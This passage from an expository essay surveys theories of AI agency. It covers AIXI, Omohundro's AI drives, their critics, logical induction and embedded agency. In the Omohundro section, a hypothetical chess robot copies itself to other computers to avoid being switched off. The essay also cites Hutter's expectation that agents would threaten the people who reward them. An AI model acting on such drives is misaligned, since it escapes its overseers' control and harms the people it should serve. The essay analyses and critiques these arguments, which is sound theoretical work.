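and AIXI leaves the button alone. If there is time for ten, it presses, because it can stop after one loss but go on collecting if the button pays. The expected reward is then $\tfrac{8}{9} \times 10 - \tfrac{1}{9} \times 10 = \tfrac{70}{9}$. So AIXI experiments whenever the information is worth the cost, without a separate rule for curiosity.

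AIXI is also guaranteed to learn. If the shortest description of the true environment is $K$ bits long, the squared errors in AIXI's predictions have an expected total of at most $K \ln 2$, however long the agent lives. For a 1,000-bit environment this limit is about 693, so the errors must eventually become negligible.

The bound applies only to the actions AIXI takes, so it may stay wrong about actions it never tries. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this can be a serious problem. Program lengths depend on the universal computer $U$, and for some choices of $U$ the shortest programs include one in which any departure from a fixed routine ends all reward for ever. AIXI may then follow the routine indefinitely, as long as it yields some reward, and never discover that departing from it would not end all reward.

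### Why nobody can run AIXI

To find the programs that fit its history, AIXI would have to run them all, and some run forever without producing the next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can identify all such programs. A computer can approximate AIXI's choice more and more closely, and Hutter notes that the approximation eventually settles on the right action. But it converges extremely slowly, and nobody can tell when it has settled.

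Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, where $t$ limits the computing time per step and $l$ limits the length of a program in bits. It searches for good decision-making programs and lets them compete:

1. Before its first action, it generates every possible string of a chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward.
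2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step it runs all the remaining programs for time $t$. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a program from being chosen every time by reporting an enormous estimate. Measured by these estimates, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. If an $l$-bit program could outperform people and had such a proof, AIXI*tl* could outperform them too.

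But there are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each step takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters or a line or two of code, there are about $10^{301}$ programs. If each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe could run $10^{18}$ programs per second, a single decision would still take about $10^{203}$ seconds. The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Checking the proofs beforehand would take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

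Hutter accepted that the factor $2^l$ was unreasonable and thought that a direct implementation would work for toy environments at best. He also noted that AIXI*tl* can switch programs halfway through a plan, which may work as badly as taking over someone else's chess game. AIXI*tl* doesn't solve Russell and Subramanian's problem either, because a bounded-optimal program has to run within its machine's limits and AIXI*tl* needs about $2^l$ times as much time as the programs it is compared with.

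### What a scaled-down version could play

Veness and colleagues built a runnable approximation of AIXI by replacing the two parts that require too much computation. The program predicts the next bit with a mixture of simple models, each using at most the last 96 bits of experience, and gives simpler models more weight. It plans by sampling possible futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones. In a simplified Pacman maze with four possible moves and $2^{16}$ possible observations, a full search four steps ahead would have about $5 \times 10^{21}$ branches, even without counting different rewards. The program sampled 500 futures per move while learning the maze.

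They tested it in nine small environments without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and finding the gold gives 10. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one report, opening the door where the gold should be has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. After two reports that agree, it is about $+6.7$. The program therefore has to learn to listen more than once.

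It came close to the best possible play in eight of the nine environments. These are the resources it needed in five of them:

| Environment | Steps of experience | Sampled futures per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze with cheese | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
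| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The ninth was the Pacman maze, where nobody knows the best policy.

This program fits the literal reading fairly well, because it estimates the total reward for each action and generally takes the action with the highest estimate. But it had only enough computing power to look 2 to 12 steps ahead, often too few to recognise that information would lead to more reward later. The programmers therefore made it take random actions while it was learning, which AIXI doesn't do.

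### From a chess robot to AI drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American AI researcher Stephen Omohundro used the idea of a utility maximiser to predict what advanced machines would do. He argued that harmless goals don't make a system harmless, because a sufficiently advanced system of any design will develop certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

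Omohundro argued that a system that pursues goals can usually achieve more by understanding and improving itself. To do so, it has to know what counts as an improvement, which is difficult when its goals conflict. In a transcript of his conference talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a machine that has to play both chess and checkers and must decide how much each matters. A utility function settles such conflicts, so he expected self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function and to act increasingly like the rational agents of economic theory. He also expected them to protect that function, because a machine whose goal is to win at chess can predict that it would win less often if someone changed it to prefer checkers.

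Self-protection follows in a similar way. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins. It wins ten a day, could run for 1,000 days, and believes there is a 0.5 chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight. If it simply plays on, it can expect

$$10 + 0.5 \times 9{,}990 = 5{,}005$$

wins. If it spends today copying itself to other computers, and this raises its chance of continuing to 0.9, it can expect $0.9 \times 9{,}990 = 8{,}991$. The robot copies itself even though its utility function doesn't mention survival. Extra computers, energy and money are valuable to it for the same reason. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that such a system would want to spread its copies over a wide area. It would still protect itself as well, because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's.

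The result depends on what the robot values and what it can consider. If it only values today's wins, copying itself loses it ten games and gains nothing. If its only possible actions are chess moves, or its model of the world contains only the board, the off switch doesn't affect its choice. Deep Blue therefore had no such drive, even though it searched for the highest-scoring move. As further examples of how the goal matters, LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a system that wants to use as few resources as possible, and one that destroys itself to make room for a more capable system with the same goal.

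From 2012 onwards, Omohundro also wrote about machines with limited resources. He argued that the best design changes as computing power grows, from fixed responses, through learning and deliberation, to something close to full rationality. This is a version of the limiting reading, and it is compatible with simple machines being nothing like utility maximisers.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence in 2012 and made it central to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as survival, unchanged goals, better technology and more resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. Theorists later proved formal versions for particular classes of agents. Bostrom used the thesis to argue that a superintelligent system could be dangerous even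 if its goal was as trivial as making paperclips.

AIXI is an awkward example of self-protection because in Hutter's model the agent and its environment are two separate machines, and neither can reach the other's internal memory. The environment can stop giving rewards, but it can't destroy the agent. Hutter noted that a real robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, before it has had time to learn to recharge. He concluded that such robots need some built-in ability to keep themselves going, as animals have reflexes. He also expected sufficiently intelligent agents to manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, if that raised their reward.

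### Goertzel's doubts about the mathematics

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building his own general AI system, had once proposed a definition of intelligence similar to Hutter's. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) called the theory of AIXI "beautiful math" but asked whether it had anything to do with real intelligence. He thought it explained little about human minds and gave no direct help in building artificial ones. Scaled-down versions worked only on very simple problems, and he saw no clear way to extend them to anything near human level.

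The experiments support him on the last point, since the program needed half a million steps of experience to play noughts and crosses well against an opponent that moved at random. Veness and colleagues had described AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour that can guide designers, as the minimax principle does in game theory, and had never offered it as a practical algorithm. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a standard can help designers without describing the systems they build, so Goertzel's question about real systems remains open.

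Goertzel also doubted that minds far beyond ours would care much about reward, which he thought might preoccupy only early minds living in scarcity. He quoted Matt Mahoney's remark that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power but don't look like reward maximisers, except perhaps evolution. One could reply that humanity and the internet aren't single decision-makers, so we shouldn't expect either to have a single utility function. The examples still count against the crude view that systems become maximisers simply by gaining knowledge and computing power.

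Goertzel made a more technical objection in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He considered the standard arguments that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. One of them, Cox's theorem, assumes that an agent reaches the same estimate however it reasons. Suppose someone estimates a bill's chance of passing as 0.6 by counting likely votes and as 0.4 by looking at similar bills in the past. To satisfy the assumption, they would have to reconcile the two estimates and do the same for all their other beliefs. Goertzel said that only a mind with unlimited computing power could manage this, so the theorem doesn't apply to real minds.

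Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate, and that science has succeeded because it comes closer to the ideal than faith or tradition. But given Dagum and Luby's hardness result, one has to show for each kind of problem that a good approximation is feasible. The ideal is still useful for finding mistakes. The person with two estimates for the same bill knows that at least one is wrong, even if they have no time to find out which.

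Goertzel (2015) turned his criticism to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He granted that the arguments for extreme danger had some logical foundation, but complained that people who had shown a disaster to be possible often wrote as if they had shown it to be likely. He also thought that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had mistaken a problem with one approach, reward maximisation, for a problem with AI in general. In his view, a system that turns the universe into paperclips is a reward maximiser with a foolish goal. Goertzel preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind continually reorganises and outgrows itself while interacting closely with a changing environment.

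However, Omohundro's argument requires planning for distant outcomes rather than a reward signal, and an open-ended mind might plan that way too. If such a mind took up a ten-year project, it would have a reason to stay running and gather resources for as long as it cared about the project. It would have less reason to protect its present goals, since changing them is part of how it develops. Goertzel's alternative therefore weakens the argument about fixed goals more than the argument about survival.

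### Loosemore's two kinds of machine

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, made the complaint about design more specific in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He argued that the predictions of disaster all assumed a "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores its knowledge in symbols with clear meanings and combines them by logical rules. It also has explicit goals and an expected utility function, which it acts to maximise.

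Loosemore contrasted this with "swarm relaxation", in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Reading works somewhat like this. If a smudged letter could be an H or an A, a reader uses the neighbouring letters to identify it, seeing an H between T and E but an A between C and T. Loosemore expected the system's goals to emerge similarly from a great deal of context, so that no single badly written goal could ruin everything. The system might calculate some utilities, but they wouldn't be central to its behaviour.

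He wrote that there were no examples of a Canonical Logical AI with general intelligence, while people provided about seven billion examples of the other kind. He therefore thought it made little sense to call any behaviour inevitable in generally intelligent Canonical Logical AIs.

All seven billion human brains come from the same evolutionary history, so as evidence they are closer to one example than to seven billion. Humans also protect themselves and acquire resources, which suggests that these drives don't depend on a logical design. Omohundro had written that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably pursue resources like human sociopaths. Humans are better evidence against this extreme version of the argument, since most people are not sociopaths.

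A relaxation network can also be described as maximising something. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that if its connections are symmetrical and its units update one at a time, each update lowers a quantity called energy or leaves it the same. But energy measures how well the units fit together and doesn't rank outcomes in the world, so it doesn't help predict whether the system will resist being switched off.

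Loosemore's main objection was that the dangerous machine contradicts itself. In the scenario his title describes, a superintelligent system that is supposed to make people happy decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure, and its programmers protest. Loosemore argued that such a system would know that its symbols may not match the world, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it had to cut its searches short, so it should take the protest as evidence that its reasoning has failed. The scenario makes sense, he argued, only if the system treats its own conclusions as beyond question, which he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought a system that noticed the contradiction would redesign itself to remove it, and that rejecting the doctrine also meant rejecting Omohundro's drives.

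His critics replied that a system can know exactly what its programmers meant and still have no reason to do it. Suppose its utility function measures only brain chemistry, and gives the drip 100 and the programmers' preferred plan 60. The programmers' protest is excellent evidence of what they want, but the scores stay the same unless the protest also makes it more likely that someone will stop the drip. Similarly, people who learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children don't usually conclude that they should give up contraception.

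This answers the charge of contradiction, because the system can doubt all its beliefs about the world and still prefer the drip. Loosemore's point about fallibility does apply to those beliefs. A system unsure whether the drip will work has a reason to test it first, and the programmers may know something relevant.

He also asked why designers couldn't add code that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that a system with the goal of making its programmers satisfied might rewire their brains. Loosemore found this absurd, because a system that was supposed to ask before acting should have asked before rewiring anyone. They seem to have had different designs in mind. A maximiser that gains utility from approval has a reason to obtain it by any available means. But if the program always asks before it acts, whatever the utilities are, then asking restricts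 the maximising, and one can't predict the system's behaviour from its utility function alone. This leaves open whether designers can make that step reliable.

### Where the candidate actions come from

A contributor to an online forum raised a different objection in these years. A literal maximiser compares all the actions open to it, but a machine with 100 possible actions at each of 500 steps has $10^{1000}$ sequences to choose from, too many to compare. Most of the difficulty is in finding a few plans worth ranking, and ranking them is easy by comparison.

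Real agents often find plans by working backwards from a goal. For example, someone who is going away needs a person to feed the pets, and that person needs a key to the house, so the owner goes to a shop that copies keys. This method may find a plan with a utility of 100 and miss one with a utility of 1,000 whose connection to the goal is less obvious. The contributor concluded that an agent's apparent preferences may come from how it comes up with actions and have little to do with its utilities.

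Another participant replied that every limited agent must skip most of the search and that this doesn't stop it from being an expected utility maximiser. The contributor answered that the claim then means little more than that an agent does as well as its limitations allow. This is a good point against the as-if reading, because to predict such an agent's choice, an observer needs to know which plans it will consider as well as how it will rank them.

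The objection is less clearly effective against Omohundro. An agent that works backwards from a goal looks for the conditions the goal requires, and almost any long-term goal requires the agent to still be running and have enough resources. The agent is therefore likely to identify survival early in its search. The outcome would be different for a system that considers only chess moves, or only plans resembling those in its training examples. The drives therefore depend on how the designers or the training produce the candidate plans, which the utility function does not specify.

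### Poe, Shannon and unlimited computing

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the study of unlimited agents on other grounds, using the history of computer chess as an example. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a human mind must be directing the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that was touring the United States. He reasoned that a machine can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move necessarily follows from another. The Turk did have a person hidden inside, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine could not play chess.

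In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly. It would work backwards from the end of every possible line of play, where the result is a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon put the number of possible games at about $10^{120}$, so no computer could search them all. But anyone who understood the procedure could see that chess doesn't require a hidden mind, and that the remaining problem was to approximate the search in a reasonable time.

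Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if nobody can say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, then nobody understands the problem yet, and faster computers won't help. They thought this was true of building an advanced AI that does what people intend. Hutter had reasoned similarly when he wrote that unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because even defining good driving is hard. He offered AIXI as a definition of the problem that AI has to solve.

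The analogy holds where the ideal leads to a practical method. In the same paper, Shannon proposed searching to a limited depth, the method that classical chess programs, including Deep Blue, later used. He also considered a program that examines only plausible moves. Such a program has to find candidates first, which is the problem the forum contributor later raised.

It holds less well when one uses the ideal to predict what a machine will do. Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a machine because it sometimes lost. He reasoned that once someone had found out how to make a machine play chess, making it win every game would be a small step. Machines have played chess for decades without playing perfectly, because that step requires an impossible amount of computation. Poe mistakenly expected an actual machine to behave like an ideal one. Anyone who infers from AIXI what an advanced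 AI will do can make the same mistake, and the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares drew does not prevent it, because that lesson is about how to understand a problem.

Some solutions also exist only because computation is limited. Public-key encryption lets two people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. In the RSA system, anyone can know a large number that is the product of two primes. Reading the messages requires the primes, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Hutter points out that decryption is easy for AIXI, because the slow procedure for finding the primes is short to write down and AIXI has unlimited time to run it. Whether public-key encryption can keep a secret from an advanced AI with finite computing power depends on how long the numbers are and whether the AI discovers a faster method, but someone who studied only unlimited agents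 would conclude that it can't.

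## Theories of agents with limited computation, 2016 to 2026

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited time to compute, is never uncertain about the factors of a number because it can always calculate them. A real machine can be uncertain about them, even though they are fully determined by the number. Classical probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, and since 2016 several theorists have tried to account for it. Others have reworked decision theory for agents that can't finish their calculations.

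### Why a perfect Bayesian knows every digit of π

A Bayesian agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and it revises them by Bayes's rule when it observes something new. One of these laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, mathematics alone makes it true, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The agent must then be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning makes the agent certain that it is false. Philosophers call such an agent *logically omniscient*, because it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. I. J. Good noticed the problem in 1950.

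Bayes's rule doesn't help a reasoner who falls short of this, because it only covers responses to observations. Someone who works out the digit with pencil and paper has learned nothing new about the outside world, but should still change how confident they are about the digit.

Requiring an agent to respect only the implications it has already proved leaves open what it should believe before it has a proof. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, this looked like evidence that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two. Probability theory gives no rule for how much more confident a mathematician should have become.

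The usual defence of the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays 1 dollar if a particular digit of pi is 7. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is 7 can buy the ticket and gain 90 cents for certain. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. An agent would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every possible bookmaker. They therefore consider only bookmakers that a reasonably fast computer program could imitate.

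### A market in mathematical claims

The resulting theory is called logical induction. Each day the reasoner publishes prices, between 0 and 1 dollar, for shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 0.75. A slow theorem prover runs alongside the market, and on day $n$ it might output every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders, and each must compute its strategy for day $n$ in a time that grows only polynomially with $n$.

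Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the statement on day 100, the trader has risked at most 50 dollars. From then on, it gains 50 cents a day as long as the price stays at 50 cents.

To define exploitation in general, let $\mathbb{W}$ be any assignment of true and false to the sentences that is logically compatible with the prover's announcements up to day $n$. If $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$, its holdings on day $n$ are worth

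$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big)$$

under that assignment. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, over all days and all compatible assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

Traders can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. If the prover then shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if it never proves which one.

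Many features of good reasoning follow from this criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of them by showing that some efficient trader could make unlimited money from any reasoner that lacked the feature. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 for ever. Every price must therefore eventually settle. A similar argument shows that the final prices obey the laws of probability.

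A logical inductor also learns patterns long before the prover confirms them. For example, a program's $n$th output might always be 0, 1 or 2, but take enormously longer to compute as $n$ grows. The inductor learns to be nearly certain by day $n$ that the $n$th output will be one of these numbers, even though checking it might take much longer. If efficient programs can't predict the digits of π, the probability that the inductor assigns on day $n$ to the $n$th digit being a 7 approaches 10%.

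A reasoner can meet the criterion even for sentences about itself. One example is a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents, which makes a share underpriced below 80 cents and worthless otherwise. The definition therefore requires traders' orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 does neither at some price in between. For a series of such sentences, the prices approach 80 cents, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents they will fall on.

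### Why the algorithm is too slow

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. On day $n$ it works as follows:

1. It takes the first $n$ programs from a list of all efficient traders.
2. It limits how much each trader can lose, scales down the trades of those further down the list, and adds all their orders together.
3. It looks for prices at which the combined order can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, however the sentences turn out.

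Since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$, the combined trader never gains more than 1 dollar in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so none can.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by trying one price list after another. For 100 sentences, there are about $10^{200}$ price lists even with prices in whole cents. Whole cents are also far too coarse, because by day 30 the possible gain must be below a billionth of a dollar.

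A cleverer search could save some of this time, but no version of the algorithm can have a predictable speed. Suppose someone could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below 1 dollar, a day after which the price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. They could then decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting until either a proof appeared or the price failed to stay above some threshold after the calculated day. One of these would always happen, because every theorem eventually gets a proof and the price of any other sentence settles below 1 dollar. But no algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is provable.

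Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend logical inductors for practical use, and compare them to Solomonoff induction. A user who cares about only one conjecture can't direct a logical inductor's computation towards it, and on any particular day its prices may violate the laws of probability. The theory therefore supports something like the limiting reading for beliefs, but only in the limit of unlimited computing time, which is different from high capability.

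### Agents that are part of their world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant list a broader set of difficulties in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the game on a screen, acts on it through a controller, and can't be changed by anything that happens in it. A real machine, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on. They divide the resulting difficulties into four problems, each of which arises when an assumption that AIXI relies on fails.

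| Problem | What AIXI assumes | What happens without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Actions reach the world through a fixed channel, so each possible action has a definite result | The agent takes only one action, and it is unclear what "if it had acted otherwise" means |
| Embedded world-models | The agent can hold a complete model of its environment | The world is larger than the agent and contains it, so every usable model leaves something out |
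| Robust delegation | The agent stays the same program for ever | It may alter itself or build a more capable successor, and has to make sure that its goals survive |
| Subsystem alignment | The agent is a single unit with one goal | Its parts may work towards different goals |

An agent choosing between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note illustrates the first problem. The agent looks for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, so it takes the five. The statement "it takes the ten" is then false, and in logic a false condition implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing. The proof was therefore correct, and checking it would reveal no mistake. AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its action as an input from outside the environment that can take any value.

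Logical induction doesn't solve the problem of how an agent should reason about actions it will not take. Such an agent needs to judge what would follow if something false were true. Before 1994, mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, any conclusion follows from assuming it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about such questions before a proof is found, but they have no guarantee of it.

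AIXI also fails on the second problem. It considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can be exactly right about a world that contains another AIXI. Approximations of AIXI avoid this difficulty, but they still have to leave things out of their models of the world. *Embedded Agency* states these problems precisely without solving them. The problems are closer to what engineers face than AIXI is, because every physical machine is smaller than the world and made of parts.

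### Learning which promises to believe

An agent can avoid the problem of untaken actions by learning from the results of its choices instead of proving things about them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops this idea for an agent that faces a long series of decisions. For each decision, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

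Suppose one option pays 0.6 and the other pays the value of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under classical theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6.

In a second example, one option always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would see that the second was worth 1 and switch to it. If it knew it would choose the second, it would see that this was worth 0 and switch to the first. A logically omniscient maximiser therefore cannot exist in this situation.

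The new theory compares the agent with a collection of *hypotheses*, for instance all programs that run within some time limit. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two requirements. It must not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run. If $\alpha_t$ is its estimate at step $t$ and $r_t$ the reward it receives, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t - r_t)$$

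must not stay above zero by any fixed amount as $T$ grows. The agent must also have a reason for ignoring attractive promises. If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must go on testing it by following its recommendation. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards from these tests fall further and further behind the promises.

For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between a bet on a new digit of π and a sure amount that varies from one choice to the next. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises a reward of 0.8. After 100 tests it has promised 80 but the bets have paid only about 50, so the agent can reject it. If another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises only 0.45, the bets pay more than it promises, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must raise its own estimate of its reward to at least 0.45. The same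 applies to promises of 0.49, 0.499 and so on. A third hypothesis recommends and promises the sure amount, so the agent's estimate must be at least that high too. Because the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn what it estimates, which it can do only by betting when the sure amount is below 0.5 and taking the sure amount when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of cases.

The same rules resolve the second example. Any hypothesis that recommends the second option earns 0 whenever the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject that hypothesis's promises and learns to take the certain 1/2, without having to work out what the second option would have yielded.

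Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computation can meet these requirements, and that they learn to avoid Dutch books. But when two of them play a game against each other, they can converge on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this includes mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so knowing that the players are rational in this sense isn't enough to predict what they will do.

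The theory also does not specify how to spend ten hours of computing time on a particular problem, a question closer to the one behind bounded optimality. The authors argue that no theory could answer that question for every problem. Their agent considers only the reward from its present decision, so the theory leaves out the long-term planning behind Omohundro's drives.

### When consistency costs too much

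In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022), the economist Modibo Camara keeps the axioms of expected utility and adds an axiom that some algorithm must be able to make the agent's choices in polynomial time. Because this axiom concerns only which choices the agent makes, it applies to the as-if reading as well as the literal one.

Camara studies an agent that makes many decisions at once and cares about their combined outcome. He proves that if its choices satisfy all the axioms, and it treats the decisions alike, its utility function must be *additively separable*. This means that it is a sum with one term for each decision,

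$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = v(x_1) + \dots + v(x_n),$$

so the agent can make each decision as if the others didn't exist. If the agent doesn't treat the decisions alike, a few of them may affect one another, but only in a limited way. The proof assumes a standard conjecture of the same kind as P ≠ NP.

A planner who stocks emergency stations shows why interactions are a problem. Each station has room for one of two kits, and the planner wants to maximise the chance that at least one station can deal with the next emergency. If each emergency can be handled by either of two kits at different stations, finding the best combination amounts to satisfying as many two-part logical conditions as possible, which is NP-hard. If the planner instead maximises the expected number of stations that can respond, the kit for each station can be chosen separately and easily.

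Suppose a planner stocks one emergency kit at each of two stations. The probability of a flood is 0.4, of a fire 0.3, and of a storm 0.2. Station 1 can stock a flood kit or a fire kit, and station 2 can stock a flood kit or a storm kit. A planner with a separable utility function puts a flood kit in both stations and is prepared with probability 0.4. A planner who chooses a kit for each station in order, remembering earlier choices, puts a flood kit in station 1 and then a storm kit in station 2, because a second flood kit would add nothing. This planner is prepared with probability 0.6. The best plan puts a fire kit in station 1 and a flood kit in station 2, which raises the probability to 0.7.

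The planner who goes station by station is inconsistent. If offered only the two complete plans, they would choose the one worth 0.7, but with all four combinations available they end up with 0.6. Still, this method is fast and always achieves at least half of the best possible coverage.

The advantage over separable choice can be much larger. Suppose there are 40 stations. Each can stock a flood kit, with a flood probability of 0.03, or a kit for a local emergency that has probability 0.02 and that no other station can handle. The separable planner chooses 40 flood kits and is prepared with probability 0.03. The station-by-station planner chooses one flood kit and 39 local ones, for a total of

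$$0.03 + 39 \times 0.02 = 0.81.$$

Camara proves more generally that an agent with limited computation can do better by its own objective by breaking the axioms. This undermines the idea that a capable agent would always remove its inconsistencies, since removing them may require too much computation or a less suitable utility function. But the theorem, like the results on planning, concerns the worst case. A machine that faces only a few decisions, or decisions with a convenient structure, may be consistent, fast and good at its task.

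### AIXI with other goals

Other theorists extended the ideal of a maximiser instead of weakening it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's total reward with any continuous utility function over histories, partly because a reward maximiser may turn against the people who reward it. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the very distant future make almost no difference to utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that earns $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, and nothing if it never presses it, can always do better by pressing one step later.

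Giving AIXI more general goals exposes a gap in its beliefs. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because no algorithm can remove all the programs that stop producing output. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it can just as well represent ignorance of what comes next. On that interpretation, AIXI has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing up the missing probability, and it judges each policy by the distribution that gives the worst result.

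The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 0.5 chance each time of ending the interaction. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. Always taking action 1 is therefore worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

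$$2 \times \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23,$$

so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, and every possible reward is at least 1, the worst case after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth $\tfrac43$, and it is the better of the two policies. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the worst case is no further reward at all, and the two interpretations agree.

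With the ignorance interpretation, an algorithm can approximate the value of a policy from below under fairly general conditions, which is not always possible with the other interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter note that this doesn't directly make AIXI's choices easier to approximate, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their agent can have a wider range of goals than AIXI, but it is also impossible to build.

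### The agent as predictor

Levine contrasts the utility maximiser with the *active predictor*, a model of agency from theoretical neuroscience. Both agents have a model of how the world works. The maximiser updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes's rule, which involves a sum over every possible state of the world. The active predictor restricts itself to a family of simpler beliefs. After an observation $x$, it adopts the belief $q$ in that family with the lowest *variational free energy*,

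$$F(q, x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log p(x).$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the exact Bayesian belief, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly $q$ approximates it. The last term, the agent's surprise at the observation, is the same for every $q$, so minimising $F$ gives the agent the best approximation in the family. The agent can calculate $F$ using an equivalent formula that avoids the sum over all states.

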